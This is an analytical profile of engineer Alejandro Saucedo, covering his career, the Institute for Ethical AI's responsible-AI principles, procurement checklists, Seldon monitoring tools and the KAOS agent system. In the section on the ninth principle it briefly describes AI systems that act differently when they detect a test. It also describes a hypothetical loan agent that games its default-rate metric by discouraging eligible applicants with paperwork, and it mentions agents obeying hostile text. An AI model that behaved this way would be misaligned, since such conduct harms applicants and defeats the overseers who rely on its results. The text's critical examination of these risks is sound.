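# Alejandro Saucedo: career, principles and policy work in production machine learning

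## Engineering career from Hack Partners to Zalando

Alejandro Saucedo is a software engineer who directs AI and data teams at Zalando, an online fashion company in Berlin. He has long been the public face of the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning, a research organisation that publishes principles for responsible AI and contributes to public policy. The institute says it was founded in 2017, and it changed its name to The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety in 2026. By his own account, he has led its contributions on several European laws, including the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk.

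Saucedo's engineering and policy work belong together because many rules for AI become tasks for whoever runs the system. In *Principles for Responsible AI*, he compared a model that recommends films with one that approves loans. A bad film recommendation does little damage, but a bad loan decision can hurt the applicant, so he wanted people more closely involved in lending, with an underwriter reviewing the model's decisions and correcting them when necessary. A regulator can require that review, but an engineer has to build the step where the software holds a decision for the underwriter, and someone has to notice if the model starts to get worse.

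### Models in live use

Production machine learning refers to machine learning models in live use and the software and people that keep them running. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, covers the practices and tools for deploying, monitoring and updating those models.

A demand forecast shows why the work continues after launch. Suppose a clothing retailer trains a model on three years of sales to predict how many winter coats it will sell each week. The model learns that sales rise when the temperature falls, and the retailer orders stock to match. Then shoppers start buying second-hand coats. The weather is just as cold and the code hasn't changed, but the forecast is now too high and unsold coats fill the warehouse.

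Engineers call this drift. It is a change in live data, or in how the data relates to the right answer, that can make a model less accurate. In the coat example, cold weather no longer brings the same sales, and this change in the relation is usually called concept drift. The inputs can also change while the relation stays the same. In a winter warmer than any in the training data, the model has to make predictions from few comparable examples.

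Monitoring means measuring a live model's inputs, outputs and performance to detect faults of this kind. The retailer can easily check a forecast's performance, but only once the week's sales are in. It can compare this week's temperatures with the training data straight away, but that check would miss the second-hand coats because the temperatures look normal. Saucedo (2020) opened *Production Machine Learning Monitoring* by writing that "the lifecycle of a machine learning model only begins once it's in production", which sums up his interest in the problem.

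### Southampton, Bloomberg and the railways

Saucedo started a computer science degree at the University of Southampton in October 2011, according to the university's news item *From Silicon Valley comes to the UK to Silicon Valley* (2012). The item covers a student contest to build consumer apps from open government data. Saucedo and two fellow students won the Southampton round with an app called Emergency Button. The win took him to Downing Street and then, in March 2012, on a tour of Californian technology companies including Google and Facebook. He told the university he was happy to stay in Europe for the next few years, and his later speaker pages put him in London and then Berlin. The Org's *Alejandro Saucedo*, a third-party career summary, lists a bachelor's degree from Southampton and some contract work as a software engineer.

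His first job at a large company was probably at Bloomberg LP, the financial data company. He worked there as a software engineer and built a treasury management system, which finance departments use to track cash and funding. PyData's *Alejandro Saucedo*, a 2018 speaker page and the fullest of his early biographies, gives the programming tools (Python, C++, C# and AngularJS) but no dates, and it is unclear whether he worked at Bloomberg before or after Hack Partners. The page lists Bloomberg last among his previous work, which would make it his earliest job if the list starts with the most recent. O'Reilly's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2019) lists Eigen, Bloomberg and then Hack Partners, which on the same reading would put Bloomberg after the railway work at Hack Partners.

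Saucedo was chief technology officer of Hack Partners, a technology consultancy for the railway sector. Two trade publications, Railway Technology and Railway-News (in *HackTrain’s Quest to Bring Innovation to the Rail Industry*), named him and River Baig as the founders of HackTrain, a hackathon where teams of programmers built prototypes on board trains. Its 120 participants boarded three ordinary passenger trains, one each for data, customer experience and infrastructure. They had 48 hours to work on industry problems, such as how to find out from passengers how busy a train was, and finished at the National Railway Museum in York. One team wrote an algorithm for rerouting trains around disruption. Another built a tool that scans a ticket and explains it to the passenger, including what "super off-peak" means on a given service.

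Baig and Saucedo followed the event with a three-month accelerator for ten young companies, which ranged in size from one or two employees to 70. The companies got mentoring from rail firms and could test their products on passengers and staff. According to Railway-News, the founders objected to perfecting a product before launching it because this took too much money and time up front and left no room for customers' feedback. Baig told Railway Technology that they wanted trials running within four to six weeks, instead of the usual six to 18 months.

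That complaint is close to Saucedo's later insistence on monitoring models after launch. But the trade press described the rail work as running events and helping start-ups, and neither article mentions him building machine learning systems. Both quote Baig and not Saucedo, so it is hard to tell who did what. Saucedo's PyData biography says he created and grew the consultancy, and doesn't mention Baig. *Alejandro Saucedo*, an undated profile from the engineering firm AECOM, more modestly calls him one of the co-founders.

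HackTrain continued after he left Hack Partners. Horizon CDT's *a weekend of rail hacking* (2018), a participant's account, covers the fifth edition, in November 2018, when the sponsors included the Department for Transport, Network Rail and Eurostar. His biographies from that year already describe Hack Partners as a past job. They also list him as the founder of HackaGlobal, a network of developer communities in more than ten countries, and mention a period at Entrepreneur First, a start-up accelerator where he worked alongside machine learning researchers.

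### Exponential, Eigen and Seldon

By 2018 Saucedo held two jobs. One was at Exponential Technologies, a consultancy he founded that worked on machine learning and DevOps, the practice of combining the work of writing software with the work of running it. Some pages give his title as chief technology officer and others as chief engineer. This is the least documented job in his record, and his biographies don't name the company's clients or indicate its size.

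Saucedo's other job was at Eigen Technologies, a legal technology company, where he was Head of Deployed Engineering according to EuroPython's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2018). Eigen applied machine learning to semi-structured text, such as contracts, which follow a loose pattern but are not laid out like a table. His department built the pipelines for this analysis, which processed documents in a series of steps spread over several machines. He managed more than ten machine learning engineers in London and New York. This is the first of his posts for which a biography gives the team's size, and the first in which his job was clearly to run machine learning.

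He had left Eigen by September 2019, when O'Reilly listed it as a previous employer. By February 2020, according to FOSDEM's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2020), he was Director of Machine Learning Engineering at Seldon Technologies, a company that makes software for deploying and monitoring models. His engineers at Eigen had built pipelines for one company's document analysis. His team at Seldon built open source and commercial infrastructure on which other organisations could run their own models, so a fault or a good design decision could have much wider effects.

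PyData's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2021) reports "over 5 million installations" of Seldon's products, but one organisation can install the same package many times, so the figure gives little idea of how many customers Seldon had or how large a team Saucedo led. His title varied during these years between Director of Machine Learning Engineering, Engineering Director and Director of Engineering, apparently without any change of duties. He was still at Seldon when he gave *Security in production machine learning systems* (Saucedo, 2022), an invited talk at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

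### Zalando

According to The Org, Saucedo joined Zalando in January 2023. The date may be wrong, because the same summary calls him a former "Director of Engineering & Applied Science at the United Nations", which looks like his Zalando title attached to the wrong organisation. But it fits the pages from the time. He was at Seldon in 2022, and PyCon DE's *Alejandro Saucedo*, from 2023, lists him in Germany as Zalando's Director of Engineering & Applied Science.

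Zalando, which began in Berlin in 2008, sells fashion and lifestyle goods online. By joining it, Saucedo went from making tools for other companies' models back to running the models of a single company, this time a very large one. He also moved up a level of management, from leading engineers at Eigen to overseeing department heads and managers in engineering and data science. He was responsible for more than ten products and one of the company's central data platforms. By December 2023, his title also included product and analytics, according to PyData's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2023).

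The models are similar to the coat forecast. *Candidate for Member-at-Large*, Saucedo's statement for a 2024 election at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, lists forecasting, natural language processing and causal inference. Causal inference tries to establish whether an action, such as a discount, caused a rise in sales or merely came before it. The Mentoring Club's *Alejandro Saucedo*, a profile he wrote, adds two methods for answering such questions. Marketing mix modelling estimates how much each kind of advertising adds to sales, and a geographic A/B test changes something in some regions and leaves others unchanged for comparison.

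In the same profile he connected his platforms with Zalando's business of more than €15 billion and over 50 million active customers. A bad forecast could be expensive at that scale, but these company totals don't measure the size of his own organisation, and his biographies give no headcount for either Seldon or Zalando. The claim that the scale of his work grew rests mainly on the layers of management below him and the number of products.

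His current title at Zalando is Director of Markets AI, Data & Platform, according to PyCon DE & PyData's *Alejandro Saucedo* (2026), the listing for a talk on 15 April 2026. It describes data and AI platforms behind the group's pricing, traffic and trading technology. A month earlier, eTail Germany's *Alejandro Saucedo*, a retail conference listing, gave the shorter title "Director of AI, Data & Platform". There is no sign of a later move, and WeAreDevelopers' profile *Alejandro Saucedo* still placed him at Zalando in August 2026.

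### Chairman, chief scientist or scientific advisor

Saucedo's position at the institute is less clear than any of his jobs. His 2018 EuroPython page listed him as its chairman in the headline and its founder in the text below. A year later, EuroPython's *Alejandro Saucedo* had "Chairman" in the headline and "Chief Scientist" as the job title. O'Reilly, a publisher that also ran conferences, listed him as chief scientist in September 2019 and as chairman that October in *Alejandro Saucedo* (2019).

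From 2020 to 2024, Saucedo was usually called "chief scientist". The one exception was the introduction to his *Principles for Responsible AI*, posted by Seldon in January 2022, which already called him "Scientific Advisor". VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran the same article as *4 principles for responsible ai*, with an author's note calling him "a chief scientist". His title still varied in 2026, when PyCon DE & PyData called him scientific advisor and WeAreDevelopers called him chief scientist.

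He may have moved from chairman to chief scientist in about 2019 and to advisor some time after 2024, though a few pages don't match this order. The 2022 article doesn't fit unless Seldon changed its introduction later. Descriptions of his duties also vary. In 2019 he led technical research on bias and on explainability, the methods and processes that show why a model gave a particular output. PyCon DE's *Alejandro Saucedo* states in 2022 that he "contributes to policy and industry standards", while his 2024 election statement says he "leads the development" of standards. None of these titles is a reliable guide to how much authority he had at the institute at a given date.

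Some of the confusion probably comes from how speaker pages are written. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, conference organisers seldom check them, and old text gets reused. The headline on Saucedo's 2019 EuroPython page repeats the 2018 one word for word, including the Eigen job, although he had by then changed the job title underneath. Ten pages that agree may therefore all repeat one statement by Saucedo. A page from the time is still better evidence than a later summary, because it records what he was telling colleagues in the field while he held the job, and they could easily have spotted a false employer. That check doesn't apply to phrases like "strong track record".

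Saucedo had "over 10 years" of software development experience in 2019 and 15 in 2024. Both figures suggest he started in about 2009, two years before he arrived at Southampton, so he seems to be counting programming he did before university.

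## The institute's principles for responsible AI

The institute gives 2017 as its founding year, but the earliest dated evidence of it is from 2018. In his PyData biography that year, Saucedo wrote that he was setting up a think-tank as a fellow of the RSA, a British society that promotes social innovation. The think-tank was meant to speed up good policymaking on safe and ethical AI. His 2018 EuroPython biography describes "The Institute for Ethical ML" in nearly the same words, so the two are probably one project. ecosyste.ms, in *Website for The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning*, dates the code repository for the institute's website to 2 March 2018. Saucedo may well have begun a few months before that, but only the institute's own statement supports the 2017 date.

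The number of founders is also unclear. *About the Institute* names two, Saucedo and Lucy Yu, a former technology policymaker who runs Octopus Energy's research institute, the Centre for Net Zero. But the same page opens by describing an organisation coordinated "by its founder", in the singular, and Saucedo called himself the founder in 2018. An older member list, the institute's *Ethical AI Network*, includes Yu as one of more than 100 volunteers. The list gives only people's outside jobs, so the lack of a founder's title there is weak evidence that she was not one.

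The institute has no permanent staff, and members contribute for a time and then leave. It looks like a volunteer network run by one or two people with demanding jobs elsewhere, and its volunteers included Seldon's chief executive and other colleagues of Saucedo's. It once said that it was building "the Bell Labs of the 21st Century", though Bell Labs employed thousands of people. The institute calls itself independent, but this is hard to check because it names no funder.

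*Machine Learning Maturity Model* sets out the institute's four-phase strategy, which aims to reach individuals through principles, organisations through processes, industries through technical standards and nations through regulation. The phases differ by audience more than by timing, since the institute was already helping with an IEEE standard on algorithmic bias when it published its first procurement checklist. The institute revised its principles when it changed its name in 2026, and described the new phase as a consolidation of its work, not a change of direction.

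### From eight principles to nine

The original eight principles were personal pledges, each beginning "I commit to". *The 8 machine learning principles*, a copy of the institute's page on the volunteering site Sharing4Good, has the full wording. By August 2026 the institute had replaced them with *Nine commitments for responsible AI*, which lists ways a system or team can go wrong and practical controls for each commitment. The table shortens both texts and gives one failure and one control for each principle.

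| Original principle | Original pledge | 2026 name | Example of a failure | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human augmentation | Assess the impact of wrong predictions and add human review when reasonable | Human Augmentation by Oversight | Review in name only | Human approval before consequential actions |
| Bias evaluation | Understand, document and monitor bias | Fairness by Calibration | Further training changes behaviour unnoticed | Separate test results for each group |
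| Explainability by justification | Keep improving transparency where reasonable | Explainability by Justification | Stated reasoning differs from behaviour | Tools that trace an output to its causes |
| Reproducible operations | Build infrastructure for reasonable reproducibility | Provenance by Reproducibility | No fixed model version | Fixed versions of models, prompts and settings |
| Displacement strategy | Document what a business needs to soften automation's effect on workers | Reskilling by Design | No retraining paths | Workforce impact assessment |
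| Practical accuracy | Fit accuracy and cost measures to the field of use | Evaluation by Observability | Undetected drift | Tests built from past incidents |
| Trust by privacy | Build and explain processes that protect people's data | Trust by Privacy | One user's data appears in another's session | Separate memory for each user |
| Data risk awareness | Consider data and model security during development | Safety by Security | An agent holds permissions its task doesn't need | Threat modelling |
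| None | None | Human Alignment by Intent | Nobody can interrupt a high-risk system | Audits of behaviour against the stated intent |

The pledges now begin "We commit to", which suits the content better because a data scientist can promise to document bias but usually can't decide that every rejected applicant gets a human review. The failure modes also help people catch a team breaking its word, because it is easier to check whether a team has pinned its model version than whether an engineer is improving transparency "where reasonable".

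The institute wrote the new set mainly for organisations that deploy a model, integrate it into other software or fine-tune it on their own data. The original principles mostly assumed a team that trained its own model, which could inspect the training data for bias. *Fairness by Calibration* describes two layers of bias in systems built on general-purpose models. The deployer inherits one from training data it can't see and adds the other through its own data, prompts and thresholds.

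This audience fits awkwardly with the institute's new mission, which is to make "frontier AI" safe, aligned and open. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and the principles don't cover most of their decisions. The institute promises, however, to point out where a duty differs for organisations that train models.

### What the ninth principle adds

The ninth principle deals with systems that score well while doing something other than what people wanted. In *Human Alignment by Intent*, the institute says this can happen if a system optimises a stand-in measure that stops matching the real aim outside training, if it behaves differently when it detects a test, or if someone repurposes it to cause harm.

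Part of this was already in the original principles, which asked engineers to choose metrics that suit the field of use. But better metrics help little if a system can detect when it is being measured. The ninth principle also covers people other than the operator. An agent that sells expensive loans to people who can't repay them may be doing what its operator intended, so the institute wants teams to define what a system must never pursue. It also wants them to be able to interrupt a high-risk system whenever it is running.

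The controls are weaker than the commitment. Teams pledge to test for deception "where reasonable", but none of the three listed controls is a test for deception before launch. They are periodic reviews of objectives, audits after deployment and monitoring for a gap between the metric and the intended outcome. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is listed only under security.

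Audits and monitoring after launch may not make up for this. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test might also do poor work that a monitor misses, and a team that deploys someone else's model has fewer ways to look inside it.

### An illustration: an agent that screens loans

Suppose a lender adds an AI agent to its loan screening. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. This one reads each application, asks for missing documents, checks a credit file and recommends approval, rejection or further review by an underwriter. The example shows how much work the principles leave to the lender.

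**Oversight.** The lender would first assess how a wrong recommendation affects an applicant, then limit what the agent can do alone. It might let the agent request a payslip but require an underwriter to approve every rejection. In *Human Augmentation by Oversight*, the institute accepts that nobody can review every step when an agent takes hundreds of actions in one task, but warns that reviewing none "may be negligent" in some contexts.

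The lender still has to decide which actions are consequential. Even a request for a sixth document may make the applicant give up, leaving no rejection for the underwriter to see. An underwriter who clears 400 cases in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each, which is probably "review in name only", though the institute sets no minimum time.

**Fairness.** The lender would test the agent separately on each group of applicants and repeat the tests whenever it changed a prompt or the provider updated the model. It would then need to decide what counts as a fair result, since the institute doesn't prescribe a measure of fairness.

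In statistics, a risk score is calibrated across groups if it means the same thing for each of them. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and in both groups half of the applicants whom the agent flags as risky would default, compared with a tenth of those it doesn't flag. The flag is then calibrated. But the first group has more defaulters overall, and the agent flags 500 of its members and only 100 of the second group's.

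| | Flagged, would repay | All who would repay | Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 250 | 700 | 36% |
| Second group | 50 | 860 | 6% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. The lender could narrow the gap by using a different threshold for each group, but a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that calibration between groups is a defensible standard only in some cases. The lender therefore has to argue for a measure in its own case and can't rely on the institute's text to settle the matter.

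Six weeks later, a rejected applicant complains. Under *Provenance by Reproducibility*, the lender would need to know which model version, prompt and settings the agent used, what data it received and which steps it took. A provider can update a hosted model at any time, so without a fixed version the lender may be investigating a different system from the one that handled the application.

This is a looser standard than the one Saucedo set out in his VentureBeat article, where reproducibility meant running an algorithm again on the same data and getting the same result. That requires the same code, model weights, environment and inputs. A lender that rents a model doesn't control the weights, and the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time of the complaint. The lender could then reconstruct the agent's steps from its records but couldn't repeat them. It also has to decide how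 long to keep those records, which contain many bank statements that it must protect under the privacy principle.

**Intent.** The lender's metric might be the default rate on approved loans. The agent could lower that rate by judging risk well, or by asking doubtful applicants for more and more paperwork until they give up. To prevent or detect the second, the lender would write down its actual aim, forbid the agent to discourage eligible people, and track how many applicants drop out. It would also need a way to stop the agent partway through a batch. The institute doesn't say how to weigh an applicant's interest in getting credit against the lender's interest in profit when they conflict.

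### Saucedo on bias and explanation

In interviews, Saucedo has gone further than the institute's principles. He told BusinessCloud, a business technology magazine, that an ethical question of this size "shouldn't fall onto the shoulders of a single data scientist". He mainly argued that more technology can't solve the problem of bias and that organisations need to bring human expertise back in.

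Saucedo wrote in a VentureBeat article that it is impossible to remove bias completely, because a machine learning model learns to discriminate between right and wrong answers. The realistic aim is to reduce undesired bias. Some of it comes from training data that reflects past prejudice, and some enters later, while a team evaluates or operates the model, so an engineer who only adjusts the algorithm will miss much of it.

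The argument depends on a very broad meaning of "bias". A lending model is supposed to treat applicants with high debts differently, and few people would call that bias. Saucedo is right that a model must distinguish between cases, but a lender may still be able to eliminate a particular unfair difference between two groups.

Saucedo's remedy is to involve domain experts early. A lawyer could help build a legal AI system and review its output, pointing out details as small as which words are capitalised. The team would automate part of the work and leave the rest to people. If a team can find no place for human review, Saucedo questions whether it should automate the process. If it goes ahead, he wants something like an ethics board to approve the use. He also favours outside regulation in proportion to the possible harm, with far more for a system that predicts prison sentences than for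 a prototype with one user.

Experts can be prejudiced too. If a lender's past underwriters turned down good applicants from one neighbourhood, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same, and an underwriter with the same habits may see nothing wrong in its output. Saucedo recognises that models can learn bias this way, since he describes algorithms as a reflection of their data. Ethics boards and regulation partly address the risk that an expert reviewer will miss the bias, because they bring in people from outside the team. Technical tests that compare the model's results across groups would also help.

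Saucedo worked for a company that sold such tools, and in the VentureBeat article he recommended explainability software to help experts interpret a model's predictions. But in *AI has a dangerous bias problem* (2022), he told Thomas Macaulay of The Next Web, a technology news site, that explainability tools can themselves be biased. He added that the domain experts he had in mind were not always technical data scientists. In *Instituting ethical standards in AI*, he complained to DataIQ that people were deploying systems because they had read an online tutorial.

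The institute's *AI-RFX Procurement Framework v1.0* required a supplier to show that its system, with or without human help, could justify a decision at least as well as an expert would. The institute observed that experts don't justify a conclusion by pointing to the neurons that fired in their brains, so it didn't require suppliers to explain every weight in a model.

Language models make that test too easy to pass because they can fluently justify almost any decision, whether or not the justification describes how they reached it. In *Explainability by Justification*, the institute lists stated reasoning that departs from a model's actual behaviour as a failure. It recommends citations that a reader can check and tools that trace outputs to their causes. A well-written rejection letter from the lender's agent would therefore be poor evidence of why the agent rejected the applicant.

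### Questions for suppliers

Many organisations buy their AI systems, so the institute turned the principles into procurement templates called AI-RFX. The name refers to the requests buyers send to suppliers, such as a request for information (RFI) to survey the market or a request for proposal (RFP) to invite bids. The core of version 1.0 was the Machine Learning Maturity Model, a checklist with one criterion for each of the eight original principles. Each criterion has questions for the supplier, with red flags for the buyer.

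On bias, for instance, the buyer asks whether the supplier can track a model's performance in live use. It is a red flag if the supplier has no way to choose metrics that raise an alert when the model gets worse. Another question covers people whose work the system automates, and the red flag is a supplier with no plan for the time this frees up. Our imaginary lender could use the questions on operations to check whether a supplier can reproduce an error from live use and go back to an earlier version of the model.

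Saucedo explained the red flags to BusinessCloud by saying that best practice is very hard to agree on, but people universally agree on what bad practice is. That is plausible for a supplier that can't say which version of its model is running, but less so for fairness, where reasonable people could look at the loan figures above and disagree about whether the agent is acceptable.

He also claimed that the questionnaire, together with the right people to evaluate the answers, is enough to separate mature AI businesses from those "selling snake oil". This seems too strong. Most of the red flags concern a missing process or document, so a supplier with good paperwork and a mediocre model could do well. The institute more carefully told buyers to use the checklist as one part of a wider assessment.

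*The AI-RFX Procurement Framework* describes the institute's current version, which keeps the eight criteria and has buyers ask suppliers for evidence. The buyer sets requirements and scoring criteria, compares the responses and carries the supplier's obligations into project delivery. The maturity model, which has four levels according to the institute's home page, now provides the scoring scale. But the model's page gives the minimum evidence for each area without defining the levels, so two buyers could score the same supplier differently.

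The institute acknowledges that none of the eight criteria covers the ninth principle. A lender buying an agent could therefore work through the whole checklist without asking what the agent is optimising or how to stop it. The institute has been drafting separate criteria for agents, and by December 2026 its list of frameworks included agentic versions of the procurement templates and the maturity model.

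There is little evidence of how well AI-RFX works in practice. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes it but records no use cases. Companies don't usually publish their procurement questionnaires, so some may have used it without saying so publicly.

### Whether human review can end

In *The Responsible Machine Learning Principles* (2020), Monitaur praised the institute's original principles for their clear language and practical examples but objected that they allowed human review to be temporary. Monitaur thought a model that keeps changing should always have a human in the loop, because models degrade and their surroundings change. Monitaur sells AI governance software, so it has a commercial interest in permanent oversight, though this doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

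The short pledge called for human review "when reasonable" and set no duration. The more specific procurement checklist had buyers ask whether a newly deployed model needed temporary human review, and whether people should review it on a schedule afterwards, perhaps weekly or yearly. A supplier could answer no to both if it had a reasonable process for deciding.

The 2026 wording is closer to Monitaur's position. The institute now wants teams to enable human oversight in every system and, in *Evaluation by Observability*, to monitor a system for as long as it operates. But it still calls for a human in the loop only in high-risk contexts, and only "where reasonable". A lender could have an underwriter check every decision at first and only a small sample later, provided it kept monitoring the results and could defend the change.

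That is probably the better rule. A person who reviews one loan at a time is unlikely to notice drift, because a slow rise in wrong rejections shows up only across thousands of cases. Monitoring can detect it, and the lender can then bring the underwriters back. For a film recommender, a permanent human reviewer would cost a lot and prevent very little harm. Monitaur has the stronger case where a single error can ruin someone, because a trend in the data appears too late to help the first people affected.

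Monitaur also complained that the institute treated reproducibility as mainly a technical need. Monitaur wanted objective, non-technical people to be able to repeat and check a model's decisions. The institute's 2026 text connects reproducibility with auditing, but the controls are still fixed versions, random seeds and metadata. The lender's engineers could follow all of them and still produce a record that the rejected applicant, or an auditor without technical training, could not use.

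## Tools, talks and surveys on running machine learning

A usable record of a loan decision has to come from the software that runs the model. Saucedo managed teams that built such software at Seldon, and in 2026 he released his own system for running AI agents.

### A loan model on Seldon's software

Seldon Core deploys trained models on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Seldon's two Alibi libraries work alongside it. Alibi Detect looks for unusual or changing data, and Alibi Explain produces explanations of individual predictions. A lender could use all three for a model that estimates whether an applicant will repay.

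The lender's engineers save the trained model to a file and write a short configuration for Seldon Core that specifies where the file is and how many copies of the model to run. Seldon Core starts each copy in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. The lender's website can then send an applicant's details over the network and get a score back. When the engineers have a new version, they can send it 5% of applications and compare the results before switching.

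Seldon Core can also log each request and its answer. It sends this record separately from the reply, so the applicant doesn't have to wait while other software analyses the data.

An outlier detector examines one application at a time. It might flag a monthly income of €4 million, probably a typing error, because nothing in the training data resembles it. A drift detector compares a batch of recent applications with the training data, because the population can shift even when no single application looks odd.

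For a number such as income, Alibi Detect can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of applicants who earn x or less. The test finds the largest gap between the training and live versions of that curve:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|

Suppose 30% of 1,000 applicants in the training data earned €30,000 or less, compared with 45% of the latest 1,000. D is then at least 0.15. If nothing had changed, D would exceed about 0.06 only 5% of the time, so the detector reports drift.

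A lender that ran this test on 20 independent features would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ is 0.64. By default, Alibi Detect divides the 5% by the number of features. That raises the threshold for D to about 0.08, and the change in income still counts as drift.

When the model rejects an application, Alibi Explain can search for an anchor, a rule that is almost always enough for a rejection whatever the other details are, such as "debt payments above 45% of income and less than six months in the current job". A precision of 0.95 means that the model still rejects 95% of the applications that fit the rule when the software varies their other details. The underwriter learns what was enough for a rejection, but not whether the model should have relied on it.

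Finally, someone has to be alerted. Seldon Core publishes measurements such as response times, and the detectors add their results. An engineer sets a rule in separate alerting software, perhaps to call whoever is on duty if income drift lasts three days. That person has to work out whether the change matters, since the extra low-income applicants may have come from an advertising campaign and the model may score them well.

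Saucedo's known role in this work was managerial. FOSDEM described him in 2020 as leading large projects on "Machine Learning Orchestration and Explainability". According to his biography for the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, he led teams working to make Seldon's products easier to scale and extend. Neither biography credits him with designing Seldon Core or Alibi, or identifies any code he wrote.

In January 2024 Seldon changed the licence for Seldon Core and both Alibi libraries. Anyone can still read the code, but companies need a paid licence to use new versions in production. In *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), the Institute for Ethical AI's latest survey of practitioners, Seldon Core accounts for 1% of the answers about serving models, while FastAPI and Flask, two general-purpose web frameworks, account for 38%. Alibi doesn't appear among the monitoring tools, but 41% of the answers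 about monitoring were in-house systems, and some of them could be using Alibi Detect.

### From software releases to agents

Saucedo gave a 15-minute talk at FOSDEM in February 2020 called "A Practical CI/CD Framework for Machine Learning at Massive Scale". CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) means automatically testing each change to a program and releasing the ones that pass. Machine learning makes this harder because a new loan model, for example, can pass every software test and still approve the wrong people.

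His later talks dealt more with what happens after a model is released. The Institute for Ethical AI's list of his past talks includes a PyCon keynote on outliers, drift and explainability and a 2021 KubeCon talk on measuring model performance. In 2022 he gave an invited talk on security in production systems at a NeurIPS workshop and spoke at PyData Global on "Industry Strength LLMs" (large language models).

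In his April 2026 talk at PyCon DE & PyData, "Production ML across 2015-2035", Saucedo reviewed the Python projects behind a decade of "messy innovation" and made predictions for the next decade, including for monitoring and agents. According to the abstract, the field has moved from being "training-centric to inference-centric". A team that trains its own model spends much of its effort on data and training, but if it rents a language model instead, more of the work is in managing each run, including what the prompt contains, what the request costs and which tools the model can use.

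The change was less visible in his own group's work. *Releasing KAOS v0.4.1!*, an April 2026 issue of the institute's newsletter, lists five other talks at the conference by current or former members of his Zalando group, none of which mentions agents in its title. Two were about forecasting, and the others covered data processing, pipelines and model tuning.

### The MLSecOps Top 10

The Institute for Ethical AI's MLSecOps Top 10 lists common security weaknesses in machine learning systems. It follows the format of the top ten for web applications kept by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. On its home page, the institute matches seven of the categories with general software risks. For example, it matches "unrestricted model endpoints" with "broken access control". The table applies those seven categories to the loan model and adds a standard defence for each.

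| Category | Risk to the lender | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model endpoints | Outsiders can query the model | Logins and limits on requests |
| Access to model artifacts | Someone copies the saved model | Encryption and restricted access |
| Artifact exploit injection | A tampered model file runs hostile code | Signed files in formats that can't contain code |
| Insecure pipeline design | One weak step exposes the rest | Threat modelling and separate permissions for each step |
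| Infrastructure misconfiguration | A default setting leaves a service open | Automatic checks of the configuration |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | An outside library contains a flaw | Vetted libraries, scans and prompt updates |
| Observability and lineage failures | Nobody notices an intrusion or can trace a decision | Protected logs of access and model versions |

Most of these weaknesses are in the software around the model, and an ordinary security team would know how to handle them. They include fewer of the problems that can arise when an agent reads hostile text and treats it as an instruction. For those problems, the institute tells teams to also consult OWASP's list of attacks on agents, and to keep a model's instructions separate from outside content.

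### KAOS and its controls

In January 2026, Saucedo announced KAOS, the K8s (Kubernetes) Agent Orchestration System, in a Hacker News forum post titled *KAOS*, under the username axsaucedo. An engineer writes a file that specifies an agent's model, tools and instructions, and KAOS starts the agent, keeps it running and connects it to other agents. The code is free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence.

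*Autonomous Agentic Systems*, a guide based on work on KAOS, gives the example of an agent that monitors a Kubernetes cluster. Every 60 seconds the agent lists the running programs, checks their status and writes a health report. Its account is read-only, so Kubernetes will reject the command if the model issues one to delete something.

The institute's home page claims five kinds of control for KAOS. The documentation supports some of them better than others.

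| Claimed control | Documented feature | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | Grants for users, groups and agents; short-lived tokens | Off by default |
| Sandboxed execution | Containers; an interpreter for model-written code | No general sandbox described |
| Budget and time limits | Caps on iterations, time and tool calls for background tasks | No cap on spending; no overall limit for always-on agents |
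| Human approval gates | None described | The lender would have to build its own |
| Replayable audit trail | Event logs and optional traces | No replay described |

According to the Institute for Ethical AI's *K8s Agent OS (KAOS)*, a gateway in version 0.7.0 checks both the user and the agent acting for that user at every step. If the service that decides on permissions fails, the gateway refuses the request. All of this is off until a lender turns it on.

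In a post about agent memory, the Institute for Ethical AI describes how an agent can leak information without being attacked. Alice tells an agent about a support problem on Monday, and on Thursday the agent uses what she said to answer Bob. KAOS is meant to prevent this by using the verified login to decide whose memories an agent can search, so the model can't retrieve someone else's. Bob's group also needs its own grant before he can access the agent at all.

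KAOS's *Agent CRD*, the reference for agent settings, lists default limits of ten iterations, 300 seconds and 50 tool calls for a background task. KAOS's *Autonomous Agent Execution* adds that the software checks these totals only at the start of an iteration. A task that has made 49 calls can therefore begin another iteration and go well past 50. When a task reaches a limit, KAOS marks it as completed and attaches a message about the limit, so an engineer who looks only at the status could think the task succeeded.

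Each iteration of an always-on agent has a time limit, 60 seconds by default, but the settings reference lists no overall limit. The notes for release 0.4.1 also describe a loop that runs until someone stops it. *Autonomous Agent Execution*, however, lists overall limits for this loop, probably because it describes an earlier design.

Neither the product page for KAOS 0.7.0 nor the settings reference describes a way to make an agent wait for a person's approval. The reference is older than version 0.7.0, so it can't rule out a newer feature, but the product page would be an obvious place to mention one. In kagent, another system for running agents on Kubernetes, the operator lists the tools that need approval, and the agent pauses before using any of them. Without something similar, KAOS would be a poor choice for an agent that can reject loan applications. *Autonomous Agentic Systems* advises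 against autonomy where a high-risk action "lacks approval controls".

KAOS keeps a log for each background task that records when every iteration started and finished. It can also use OpenTelemetry to trace model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents, but tracing is off by default. The documented fields for a tool call include the tool's name but not its inputs or results. An auditor could see that the loan agent checked a credit file, but might need other records to see what it read there.

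A sandbox confines a program so that it can't affect anything outside. Containers partly do this, and release 0.4.1 added support for Monty, a restricted Python interpreter for code that a model writes. The documentation doesn't describe a way to confine everything an agent does.

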